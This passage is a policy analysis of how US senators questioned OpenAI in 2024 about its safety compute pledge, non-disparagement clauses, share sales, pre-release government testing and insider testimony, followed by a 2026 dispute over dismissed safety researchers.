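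The day after that story, the paper reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent a letter of complaint to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 July. The SEC, the federal regulator of financial markets, pays rewards to people who report violations and forbids companies to obstruct them. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them give up the rewards, and used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC. They also sent the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, whose office shared it with reporters, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

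### Twelve questions and one reply

Senator Brian Schatz led the first letter, dated 22 July 2024 (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Three other Democrats, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, also signed it, as did Angus King, an independent. The senators asked 12 questions and set a deadline of 13 August. They signed as individuals, not for a committee, so OpenAI did not have to reply.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks early. *AI #76*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, goes through the reply question by question. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, quoted other parts of it in a letter that Warren's office (2024) published on 8 August. The grades below are based on those two accounts and on press reports.

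| Question | Reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI keep its pledge of 20 percent of computing for safety, and how? | Yes, counting all its safety work; no steps, no figure | Restatement; new information on what counts |
| 2. Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement clauses? | Yes, except mutual ones | Restatement |
| 3. Will it drop other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from share sales? | It has never cancelled vested equity; nothing on sales | No answer |
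| 4. How can staff raise safety and security concerns, and have any raised cybersecurity? | An anonymous "Integrity Line" since March 2024; nothing on cybersecurity complaints | New information, though slight |
| 5. How does it stop thieves and foreign states from taking its models? | Limits on access and other controls, in general terms | Restatement |
| 6. Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for suppliers? | Its staff handbook bans retaliation and allows reports to government | New information |
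| 7. Can independent experts test systems before release? | Yes; more than 100 outside experts for GPT-4o | New information, though slight |
| 8. Will independent experts help with testing and governance? | Yes; a recently created safety committee | Restatement |
| 9. Will government agencies get the next model to test before release? | An agreement on early access is on the way | New information; promise, though conditional |
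| 10. What misuse has it seen since release, and what has it learned? | A few malicious users it had already reported | Restatement |
| 11. Will it publish studies of the effects of models already in use? | Nothing | No answer |
| 12. How will it meet its voluntary commitments to the White House? | Praise for the commitments; no plan | Restatement |

Mowshowitz judged two of these answers more harshly, finding no answer to question 6 and a "no" to question 9, but the passages Warren and Trahan quoted show that Kwon had addressed both. His reading of most of the other answers is hard to dispute. He accepted that a company has every right to refuse to answer senators, but objected that OpenAI had left so much out without admitting it. Kwon had written general statements about the company's safety work, and readers had to search them for the answers.

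Some vagueness was reasonable in OpenAI's public answer to question 5, since details would have helped the thieves the senators were worried about, though OpenAI could have offered a private briefing. The gap in its answer to question 4, on whether staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity, is harder to excuse. Mowshowitz thought the answer was plainly yes, because Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had publicly described his warnings about the company's security.

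The reply to question 7 mentions 100 outside experts, but the press had reported that time for testing was short, and even that many experts can't do much with a model if they get it a few days before launch. The senators cited the newspaper's story on GPT-4o in a footnote to that question, but they did not ask in any of their 12 questions how many days the tests had lasted, so Kwon did not have to give a number.

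Kwon also pointed to OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework. Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, compared the framework's testing rules with the GPT-4o evaluation and concluded that OpenAI had not met its own commitments and had not admitted it, according to thezvi. He also pointed out many questions that Kwon's letter had left open. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's shortcuts were reasonable in themselves, because GPT-4o was not a large advance on GPT-4, but he also thought that a company making an exception to its safety rules has to be clear about it.

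In OpenAI's reply, Kwon wrote that the company had held back Voice Engine and its video generator, Sora, partly for safety reasons. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for this but noted that it also had practical reasons to wait.

### The 20 percent computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. Compute means computing power, which is scarce in AI research.

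The 20 percent was therefore a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of any it secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and another 900 by July 2027, the pledge would require 20 units over the four years. That is 2 percent of the total, whereas a fifth of the total would be 200 units.

The senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources", omitting that the pledge covered only computing the company had secured by July 2023. Kwon answered that in July 2023 OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing "we had secured", to be spent over a "multi-year period". His answer was accurate, but it left out the four-year term and did not make clear that the senators had misread the pledge. Altman was less precise in a post the next day, writing of "at least 20% of the computing resources". NDTV's *OpenAI Says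 Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) then reported a promise of 20 percent of the company's computing, without limiting it to what the company had in 2023.

Most of the argument, however, was about what the computing was for. Kwon wrote that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. Mowshowitz called this a lie. He argued that OpenAI had promised the computing for the safety of future, more capable models, and could not count toward the pledge its work on making current models behave well, which also makes them more useful to customers.

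The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI on one point, Kwon's statement that other teams' work could count toward the computing pledge. It described the Superalignment team as the company's main bet in basic research, but added that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for use in products. The company had promised computing for a problem and had not reserved it for one team.

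He had less basis for extending the pledge to "AI safety" in general. OpenAI had announced the computing for aligning superintelligence, which means making systems far smarter than people act as people intend. Safety work at a company that sells chatbots also includes blocking fraudsters and filtering abusive text, which contribute little or nothing to that problem. If OpenAI counts such work, it could meet the broader pledge while devoting very little computing to superintelligence alignment.

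Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI spent. The senators cited a May 2024 *Fortune* report that it had never fulfilled the pledge, and Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month. But the announcement set no yearly minimum, so OpenAI could have spent almost nothing by 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule until July 2027. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over much of the remaining alignment work, left for its rival Anthropic days after Kwon's letter. However, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Mowshowitz doubted Schulman's account of his reasons.

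The wording of question 1 also made evasion easier. The senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps if it planned to honour the pledge, and to give the actual percentage only if it did not. Kwon answered yes, so he did not have to give a percentage, but he described no steps either. The senators could have made the question stronger by asking how much computing OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement and how much of that it had since used for superintelligence research.

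No outsider has shown that the letter changed how OpenAI used its computers. But in response, a senior executive put the company's broad reading of the pledge in writing, which will be useful to anyone who checks the pledge when the four years end.

### The non-disparagement clauses

OpenAI had already promised to drop its nondisparagement clauses when the senators asked about them. On 23 May it said it would remove them from its standard departure papers and release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", Quartz reported. A mutual clause also forbids the company to criticise the employee. Kwon's answer two months later repeated the commitment and the exception.

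Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's wording would still let it insist on mutual non-disparagement clauses when people left. A mutual clause protects the employee's reputation, but it stops the employee from criticizing the company just as a one-sided clause does. The senators had asked about permanent clauses without distinguishing the two kinds, and Kwon did not disclose how many former employees remained bound.

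OpenAI probably made the change it announced on 23 May because of Vox's reporting and anger among its staff, since it acted within a week of the first story. The senators' letter was sent on 22 July, too late to have caused the change.

Kwon also reported that OpenAI had later sent staff a follow-up message, in July, and updated its documents. The senators' letter has a better claim to some influence on this step and may have sped it up, but the whistleblower complaint explains the July changes at least as well, because the SEC, unlike the five senators, can punish a company for contracts that obstruct whistleblowers. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) noted that OpenAI had posted about its revision of the contracts, "possibly in response to the letter". However, a spokesperson had already told the *Washington Post* about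 changes to the departure process for its story on the complaint, which ran nine days before the senators wrote. Grassley's staff had also called OpenAI on 19 July.

The whistleblowers had complained about more than non-disparagement. An employee who is free to criticise OpenAI may still fear that a confidentiality clause forbids giving documents to a regulator. Kwon wrote that the staff handbook "makes clear" that employees may report to any government agency. A week later Warren and Trahan asked which would prevail if the handbook and a signed contract conflicted. The question mattered because a former employee worried about a lawsuit will look at the contract, and a company can usually rewrite its handbook at any time.

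Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the five senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the fear of speaking up, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He also wanted to know what OpenAI was doing to become an organisation that welcomed oversight.

### Who may sell shares

OpenAI's stock did not trade on an exchange, so employees could sell it mainly through tender offers, in which investors agree to buy a limited amount at a set price. That gave the company a second way to punish a critic. It could leave a former employee's equity untouched but exclude that person from the tender offers. The former employee would then hold shares worth millions on paper with little way to sell them.

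Former employees had noticed this before the senators did. In late May, one of them asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers, and in what circumstances, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024). A spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed, but did not say who was eligible.

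About a week later, OpenAI changed its stock sale rules, according to an internal document described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In at least two earlier sales, former staff could sell only $2 million of stock each, while current staff could sell $10 million. Former staff typically sold months after current staff, and those who had joined competitors could not take part. The new rules set the same limit for everyone and let people at competitors sell. OpenAI also gave up its power to make holders sell their stake back at "fair market value" whenever it chose. If people wanted to sell more than investors would buy, though, current employees still came first.

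When the senators asked about exclusion from share sales a month later, Kwon could therefore have given a favorable answer. He did not mention sales, and wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which question 3 had not asked about.

His reasons are unclear. The senators had asked OpenAI to remove *any* term that could penalise people who spoke out. A plain yes might have covered the remaining preference for current staff, and also the "donation rounds", in which the company let current employees give shares to charity, with tax benefits, but promised former ones nothing. Or the lawyers may just have reused a safe paragraph. Either way, the senators did not get a written commitment on this point, which OpenAI would have found much harder to drop than an internal document it can change quietly.

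The next large stock sale tested the new rules. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 current and former employees. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reported that each could sell up to $10 million. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found a competitor, seemed to qualify.

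The preference for current staff still mattered. Eligible holders had $2 billion of stock to sell, so up to $400 million of it might go unsold, and former employees would bear the shortfall. OpenAI guaranteed them sales of only $2 million each, the same as their old limit. They were better off than a year before, but had less certainty of being able to sell than current staff.

OpenAI made this improvement a month before the senators' letter, after former staff and CNBC had raised the same point, so the letter did not cause it. There is no evidence that question 3 affected the December sale.

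### Early access for the AI Safety Institute

In Question 9, the most useful of the twelve, the senators asked OpenAI to commit to letting government agencies test, before release, its next foundation model, the large general-purpose kind on which it builds products. The natural tester was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had recently set up inside NIST to study the risks of advanced AI.

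Kwon did not commit, but he disclosed that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give the institute early access to its next model. Altman wrote in his post that the two sides had been working on the agreement. These seem to have been the first public statements about the talks. Kwon also cited OpenAI's support for a Senate bill, S. 4178, that would have given the institute a basis in law.

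Warren and Trahan then asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release. On 29 August it announced agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

The announcement of the 2024 agreement mentioned no power to delay or stop a release, no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that withdrew. NIST does not regulate companies, so the institute could not delay or stop a release on its own authority. If it found a serious danger, it could tell OpenAI, and OpenAI would decide what to do. The agreement gave the government much less power than Altman had proposed in 2023, when he called for an agency that could refuse or revoke licences.

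It led to a joint evaluation of OpenAI's model o1, which the institute and its British counterpart carried out before the model's full release and published in December 2024. OpenAI therefore changed its practice on the matter raised in Question 9, though it remained free to stop taking part.

The senators probably played a small role in that change. OpenAI signed five weeks after their letter, so they could have had some influence. But Kwon was already describing advanced talks nine days after the senators wrote, and a company rarely gets that far in nine days. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence, because the five senators had not written to it, yet it signed the same kind of agreement and the institute announced the two together. The institute's own efforts better explain both signatures. The senators' letter more plausibly made the talks public a month early.

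### Grassley's three questions

Before Grassley wrote to Altman, his staff spoke to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July and requested its past and current employment agreements. Grassley's spokesperson said OpenAI had not supplied them by 1 August, the day the senator made the request public. In his letter, Grassley (2024) asked Altman to answer three questions by 15 August.

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies.
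2. How many employees had asked the company since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities, and what had it decided each time? He asked for the records.
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what grounds and with what outcome?

The first question improves on the Schatz letter because it asks for the contracts themselves, and a summary can leave out terms. The second concerns the oddest of the whistleblowers' allegations, that employees needed the company's consent to report it to the authorities. The number of requests for consent would have been hard to interpret, since zero could mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask. Grassley had good reason to put the third question to the company, since the SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential.

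OpenAI responded through the press. A spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the company's whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, and that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Altman posted much the same on X. OpenAI thus answered the first half of Grassley's first question by repeating what it had already announced. The statements included no contracts, no count of requests and no information about the SEC.

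Senator Grassley does not appear to have published any later private answer from OpenAI. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office in 2025, still referred to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements. That wording would be cautious if he had OpenAI's contracts, though it covers the whole industry. Grassley had written to OpenAI in 2024 as ranking member of the Budget Committee, without the votes for a subpoena. By 2025 he chaired the Judiciary Committee, where he could bring a subpoena to a vote, and he was promoting the whistleblower bill.

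### Warren and Trahan's follow-up

Warren and Trahan wrote to OpenAI eight days after Kwon's reply and used it as their starting point. They gave the company until 22 August to answer five groups of questions.

1. On the Integrity Line, they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it.
2. On the handbook, they wanted every version since January 2022, and the answer on which document prevailed over the other.
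3. On the non-disparagement clauses, they wanted copies of the messages sent in May and July and of the revised documents.
4. On safety reviews, they wanted a list of every case in which a product had bypassed them, and a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto.
5. On conflicts of interest, they asked for OpenAI's new policy and for any investigation of Altman by the board's audit committee.

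Warren and Trahan's letter was the best designed of the three. They asked for usage figures for the hotline Kwon had described and a copy of the message he had mentioned. A company can describe a hotline at no risk, but a count of zero reports in five months would have raised the suspicion that staff did not trust it or did not know about it. The letter's weakness was that it made about twenty requests with a two-week deadline, and the two lawmakers could not compel an answer to any of them.

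The safety questions also covered the safety board that Altman had described to Kennedy in 2023. Kwon wrote that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve decisions to release models "above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was and how the board decided, with a specific failure in mind. In 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, in a new version of Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it. The episode became public only in June 2024, a year after Altman had told Kennedy about the board.

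Altman had told Kennedy under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. Warren and Trahan wrote about his other holdings, which the *Wall Street Journal* had valued at $2.8 billion or more and which included companies that did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, and when OpenAI agreed to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose 10 percent and his stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer from which OpenAI later planned to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan asked whether anyone had required him to sell such holdings or stay out of decisions that affected them.

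No public reply to any of the five groups has surfaced. There is fairly good evidence that the public got no answer on conflicts of interest, because the House Oversight Committee was still asking about them in May 2026. Its chair, James Comer, wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed details of its audit committee, and he requested a briefing on the committee and every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. By then larger sums were involved. Altman had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Comer, a Republican with the power to issue subpoenas, cited newspaper reports for all of this. He did not mention that Warren and Trahan had asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy 21 months earlier.

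## The September 2024 hearing with former insiders

On 17 September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside large technology companies or helped to govern one. According to his office, it was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Hawley, still the ranking member, said that executives who testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying, and that the subcommittee would now start to test their promises.

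Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's alignment research for three years and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and then at Google, where she started a team on ethical AI. David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

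| Witness | Saw at first hand | Forecast or judgement | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | OpenAI's board | Human-level AI within 10 or 20 years is a real possibility | Compulsory disclosure, licensed auditors, clear liability |
| Saunders | OpenAI's safety research and internal security | At least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years | Outside testing before and after release, an independent oversight body |
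| Mitchell | Research and promotion incentives at Microsoft and Google | Training data can reveal in advance much of what a model will do | Documented data and models, audits, research grants |
| Harris | Meta's safety teams; lobbying in California | Many harmful uses of AI are still to come | Liability, licensing, labels that are hard to remove from AI content |

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell also wanted better protection for whistleblowers.

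### What each witness had seen

Saunders made the most serious specific allegation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he stated that for long periods OpenAI had weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

He also testified that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. When Blumenthal asked about staff incentives, Saunders said the company would often tell customers that a product would ship by a certain date and only then decide how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. He said OpenAI also valued "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt secure systems that slowed researchers down.

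As a member of the Superalignment team, he knew from experience that its members were working out their methods as they went along. But he was inferring other people's reasons when he said that its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources. Jan Leike, his former manager, had publicly described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, which supports his account. Schulman, who left later, denied that a lack of support had driven him out.

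Saunders thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, and said many colleagues at OpenAI had said similar things. This is useful evidence of what the staff believed, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, since working at a company does not make a person's forecasts reliable. He also warned that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI announced o1 seven months after he left, so he can't have seen the tests of this ability as an employee.

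In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that many scientists at the leading AI companies expect to build AI as capable as people within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three, and that many of them think the result could be disastrous. Yet at some companies, she wrote, the launch date determines how much safety work staff can fit in beforehand, which she compared to planning a rocket launch the same way.

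Toner based most of her statement on her policy research and industry contacts. The lesson she explicitly drew from her time on OpenAI's board was "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging that there were limits on what she could discuss. She gave two examples that the press had already reported. The first was Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India. The second was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, while people inside the company worried they could not fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner had left the board six months before that launch.

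Her requests were more detailed than her disclosures. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to report on their training data, tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents. She also wanted a federal authority to license auditors, who could check confidential material without publishing it. When Hawley asked about the argument that regulation would give China the lead, she called it "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate".

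In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) traced her concern to 2015, when she gave an AI system photographs of a huge oil terminal explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system, whose training data leaned towards cheerful language, commented on how great it was. At Google, she found that promotions and pay rises pushed staff to launch as much as possible. She and her colleagues therefore created a form of safety documentation that staff could launch, the model card, which is a short document describing a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups of people.

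Mitchell wanted companies to document their training data in detail and show the confidential parts to vetted outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement. She also suggested that laws should state what a company must demonstrate, such as fair performance across protected groups, instead of prescribing how its engineers work. That distinction could help senators draft a bill, because rules about engineering methods may go out of date sooner than rules about results.

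Harris's most useful first-hand evidence came from helping to write two California bills on deepfakes and elections. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he said that technology lobbyists arrived at the last minute to change "shalls" to "mays", which turns a duty into an option. He also reported that the two safety teams he had served on at Meta no longer existed. He told the senators that at least two of the biggest companies used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear chasing the industry. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to do a little better on safety than the worst one.

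Harris had worked on bias, deepfakes and elections, and he said his background was not in AGI. But when he attended conferences of researchers who worried that AI might wipe out humanity, he found that they wanted much the same laws as he did.

Mitchell, Harris and Saunders independently described incentives that favour speed, which is stronger evidence than a single account would be. Mitchell said nobody earns a promotion for "the bad headlines that never exist". An acquaintance had told Harris much the same about Facebook's election team. This evidence is anecdotal, but a committee could check it by asking companies for their promotion criteria.

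### How to test an insider's claim

An oath discourages lying but doesn't correct a faulty memory or a one-sided view. Four questions help to sort strong claims from weak ones.

1. Did the witness see the event, or hear about it from colleagues or the press?
2. Does the claim contain a date, number or name that a document could disprove?
3. Does someone with a different interest confirm it?
4. Has the company replied, and does its reply cover the same period?

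The India episode is the best supported, mainly because Microsoft later confirmed it. Toner also sat on OpenAI's board when it happened, although she relied on published accounts in her testimony. Saunders was well placed to see the security weaknesses he described, and he was specific about who could have stolen what, but he did not say when the weaknesses existed or how they worked. Aschenbrenner's public warnings about OpenAI's security lend his account some support.

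Saunders's broader charge that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour is harder to check, since every company trades some testing for speed. OpenAI has given one example itself, by admitting that it squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. His forecasts can't be checked this way, and senators should weigh them as opinions.

### GPT-4 in India and Altman's assurance

Altman had testified in 2023 that before releasing any new system, OpenAI "conducts extensive testing", brings in outside experts and puts safety and monitoring systems in place. Hawley read the passage to Toner and asked whether it was accurate in her experience.

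Toner answered that "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way." Her answer was more favorable to Altman than Hawley seemed to expect, and she had served on the board that dismissed him. She said the real questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A company could truthfully say it had tested a product whether it brought in its safety team when it first designed the product or handed the team a finished version a couple of weeks before launch. She added that she was describing the industry in general, not a specific incident at OpenAI.

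The Bing test shows how such a statement can be accurate but omit something important. The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2022, while preparing a major launch, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval, according to Toner. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

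OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board with Toner, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central also reported that Altman attended the meeting without sharing the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

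Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, made the initial denial to the *New York Times*, and the company later withdrew it. Microsoft's first public account of GPT-4 in Bing had also been incomplete. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft said that Bing had been running on the model for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's statement matched the February launch of the new Bing, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper on its safeguards, but left out the Indian users who had encountered the model the year before.

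Altman's statement is literally consistent with the India episode, because he was talking about systems that OpenAI releases and Microsoft ran this test. The lack of approval means only that the joint board had not cleared GPT-4, not that nobody had tested it. But in that statement Altman did not tell senators what OpenAI could do if a partner ignored the safeguards, and in this case the safeguards evidently had not bound Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

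The omission matters more in Altman's June 2023 letter to Kennedy, which described the safety board as part of OpenAI's process for deciding on releases without mentioning that a partner had already bypassed it. If Altman knew, he withheld the best available evidence of how well the safety board worked. The account of the board meeting implies that he did know, but the denial by OpenAI's lead counsel leaves that unsettled. Kennedy had asked only which tests a model must pass, so Altman could leave out the bypass without giving a false answer.

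### Security at OpenAI

OpenAI had also given assurances about security. Altman's written testimony in 2023 mentioned audit reports on the company's security controls, and Kwon told senators in July 2024 that it limited access to its models. Saunders described weak access controls that OpenAI's own engineers could get around. An audit can confirm that a company has controls without showing that a determined employee couldn't defeat them.

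Both accounts could be true, because Saunders could speak only for the period up to February 2024, and OpenAI might have fixed the weaknesses by the time Kwon wrote five months later. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. Kwon's letter is the nearest thing to a public reply, but it predates the hearing by seven weeks and is too general to show whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses.

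Saunders said that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4, though he did not allege that anyone had. A foreign government would have needed to recruit or hack only one of those people. OpenAI could answer him by giving the dates when it found and fixed the weaknesses, and the results of any outside attempt to break in. Senators could have asked for this information privately.

### What insiders can add, and what they can't

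Executives tend to describe a company's rules, and lawyers tend to write its letters, but a former employee can describe what happened when a rule got in the way of a product launch. Toner described a failure of the safety board that Altman had told Kennedy about, and Saunders described who could have gotten past the security controls that Kwon had listed. Insiders can also tell investigators which documents to request. Toner's testimony suggests requesting the board's approval records, and Saunders's suggests requesting product launch schedules.

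The hearing disclosed fewer new facts than its title suggested. Both of Toner's examples had already been published. When Hawley asked her to explain her earlier statement that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, she said she could elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She named the joint safety board as one of the processes she meant, but didn't say what Altman had told the directors about it. Saunders's allegation about security was probably the most important new information.

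The witnesses' knowledge was also becoming outdated. When Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the AI Safety Institute three weeks earlier, Toner said she had not seen the details, and Mitchell did not know much about them either. Toner welcomed the agreements but thought their success would depend on when the institute got access and to what. She expected most of the testing to take place in private, and advised Congress to ask the institute how it was going.

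Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over concerns about safety, but only Saunders testified that he had resigned for that reason. All four criticised the industry and favoured regulation, and Harris and Saunders explicitly endorsed the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted. People who had left on good terms, or who thought that their employer's safety work was adequate, did not testify, so the hearing could establish that a problem existed but not how common it was.

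OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had no witness on the panel to dispute a date or supply missing context. Hugging Face had no representative there either when Harris criticised it for continuing to host versions of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, that had been trained on images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face at the time but was testifying in a personal capacity, and the committee's witness list gave only her former post at Google. She said that she had not known about this and would like to follow up, so the senators heard no answer from the company. They could have put the accusation to Hugging Face in writing afterwards, and Saunders's claims to OpenAI.

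Witnesses may also have been more candid because the companies were absent. A former engineer might speak less freely beside an executive whose company has lawyers watching. If senators heard from insiders first and then gave the companies a list of specific claims to answer, they would keep that advantage and still test the evidence.

### What happened to insiders afterwards

Three of the four witnesses had asked for better protection for insiders like themselves. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, listed whistleblower protection first among the recurring recommendations. Toner explained that whistleblower statutes generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but few laws governed AI safety, so a company could take serious risks without breaking the law. An employee would have to guess whether a safety problem counted as a financial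 matter for the SEC.

Saunders, who had faced OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement, wanted protection for people who report serious harm as well as crime, and a government office that understood the subject. Mitchell had tried to learn the whistleblowing rules on her own and found no guidance inside companies. She wrote that a company could easily punish a whistleblower and claim another reason, since most American employers can dismiss staff at will. Grassley's 2025 whistleblower bill addressed this gap in the law.

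On 1 October 2026, two years after the hearing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The paper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not say what they had shared.

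The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR had published its findings in August. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

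On 9 October OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said, without being more specific, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it material that the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule mainly against employees it finds inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the text of the policy, the terms of METR's access, and the messages themselves. OpenAI's statements included none of these. Korbak's account also leaves unclear whether METR received the material in all three cases.

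Kwon's assurance to senators in 2024 would have been little help to the researchers because it covered reports to government agencies, and METR is not one. In the open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony, signatories had asked companies to let staff take concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", a description that fits METR well. Korbak, though, said he was doing work his employer had assigned, and did not describe himself as a whistleblower.

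The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. Toner had recommended independent auditors in 2024 because they could examine confidential material and check whether a company was telling the truth. Auditors need employees to answer their questions, and OpenAI's staff now have a reason to hesitate, even if the company applied its rules fairly.

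## Letters to Meta about its open model and to many firms about their promises

In June 2023, two senators wrote to Meta about the leak of its language model LLaMA. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the same questions to many firms at once, including 26 on one day in May 2024. The questions to Meta were more pointed than Warner's, which were broader. Warner published the replies he received, but it is unclear whether Meta ever answered the two senators.

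### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA's weights, the numbers the model had learned in training, to researchers it had approved. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it. OpenAI and Google did not release the weights of their best models. Within days of LLaMA's release, someone had put a full copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

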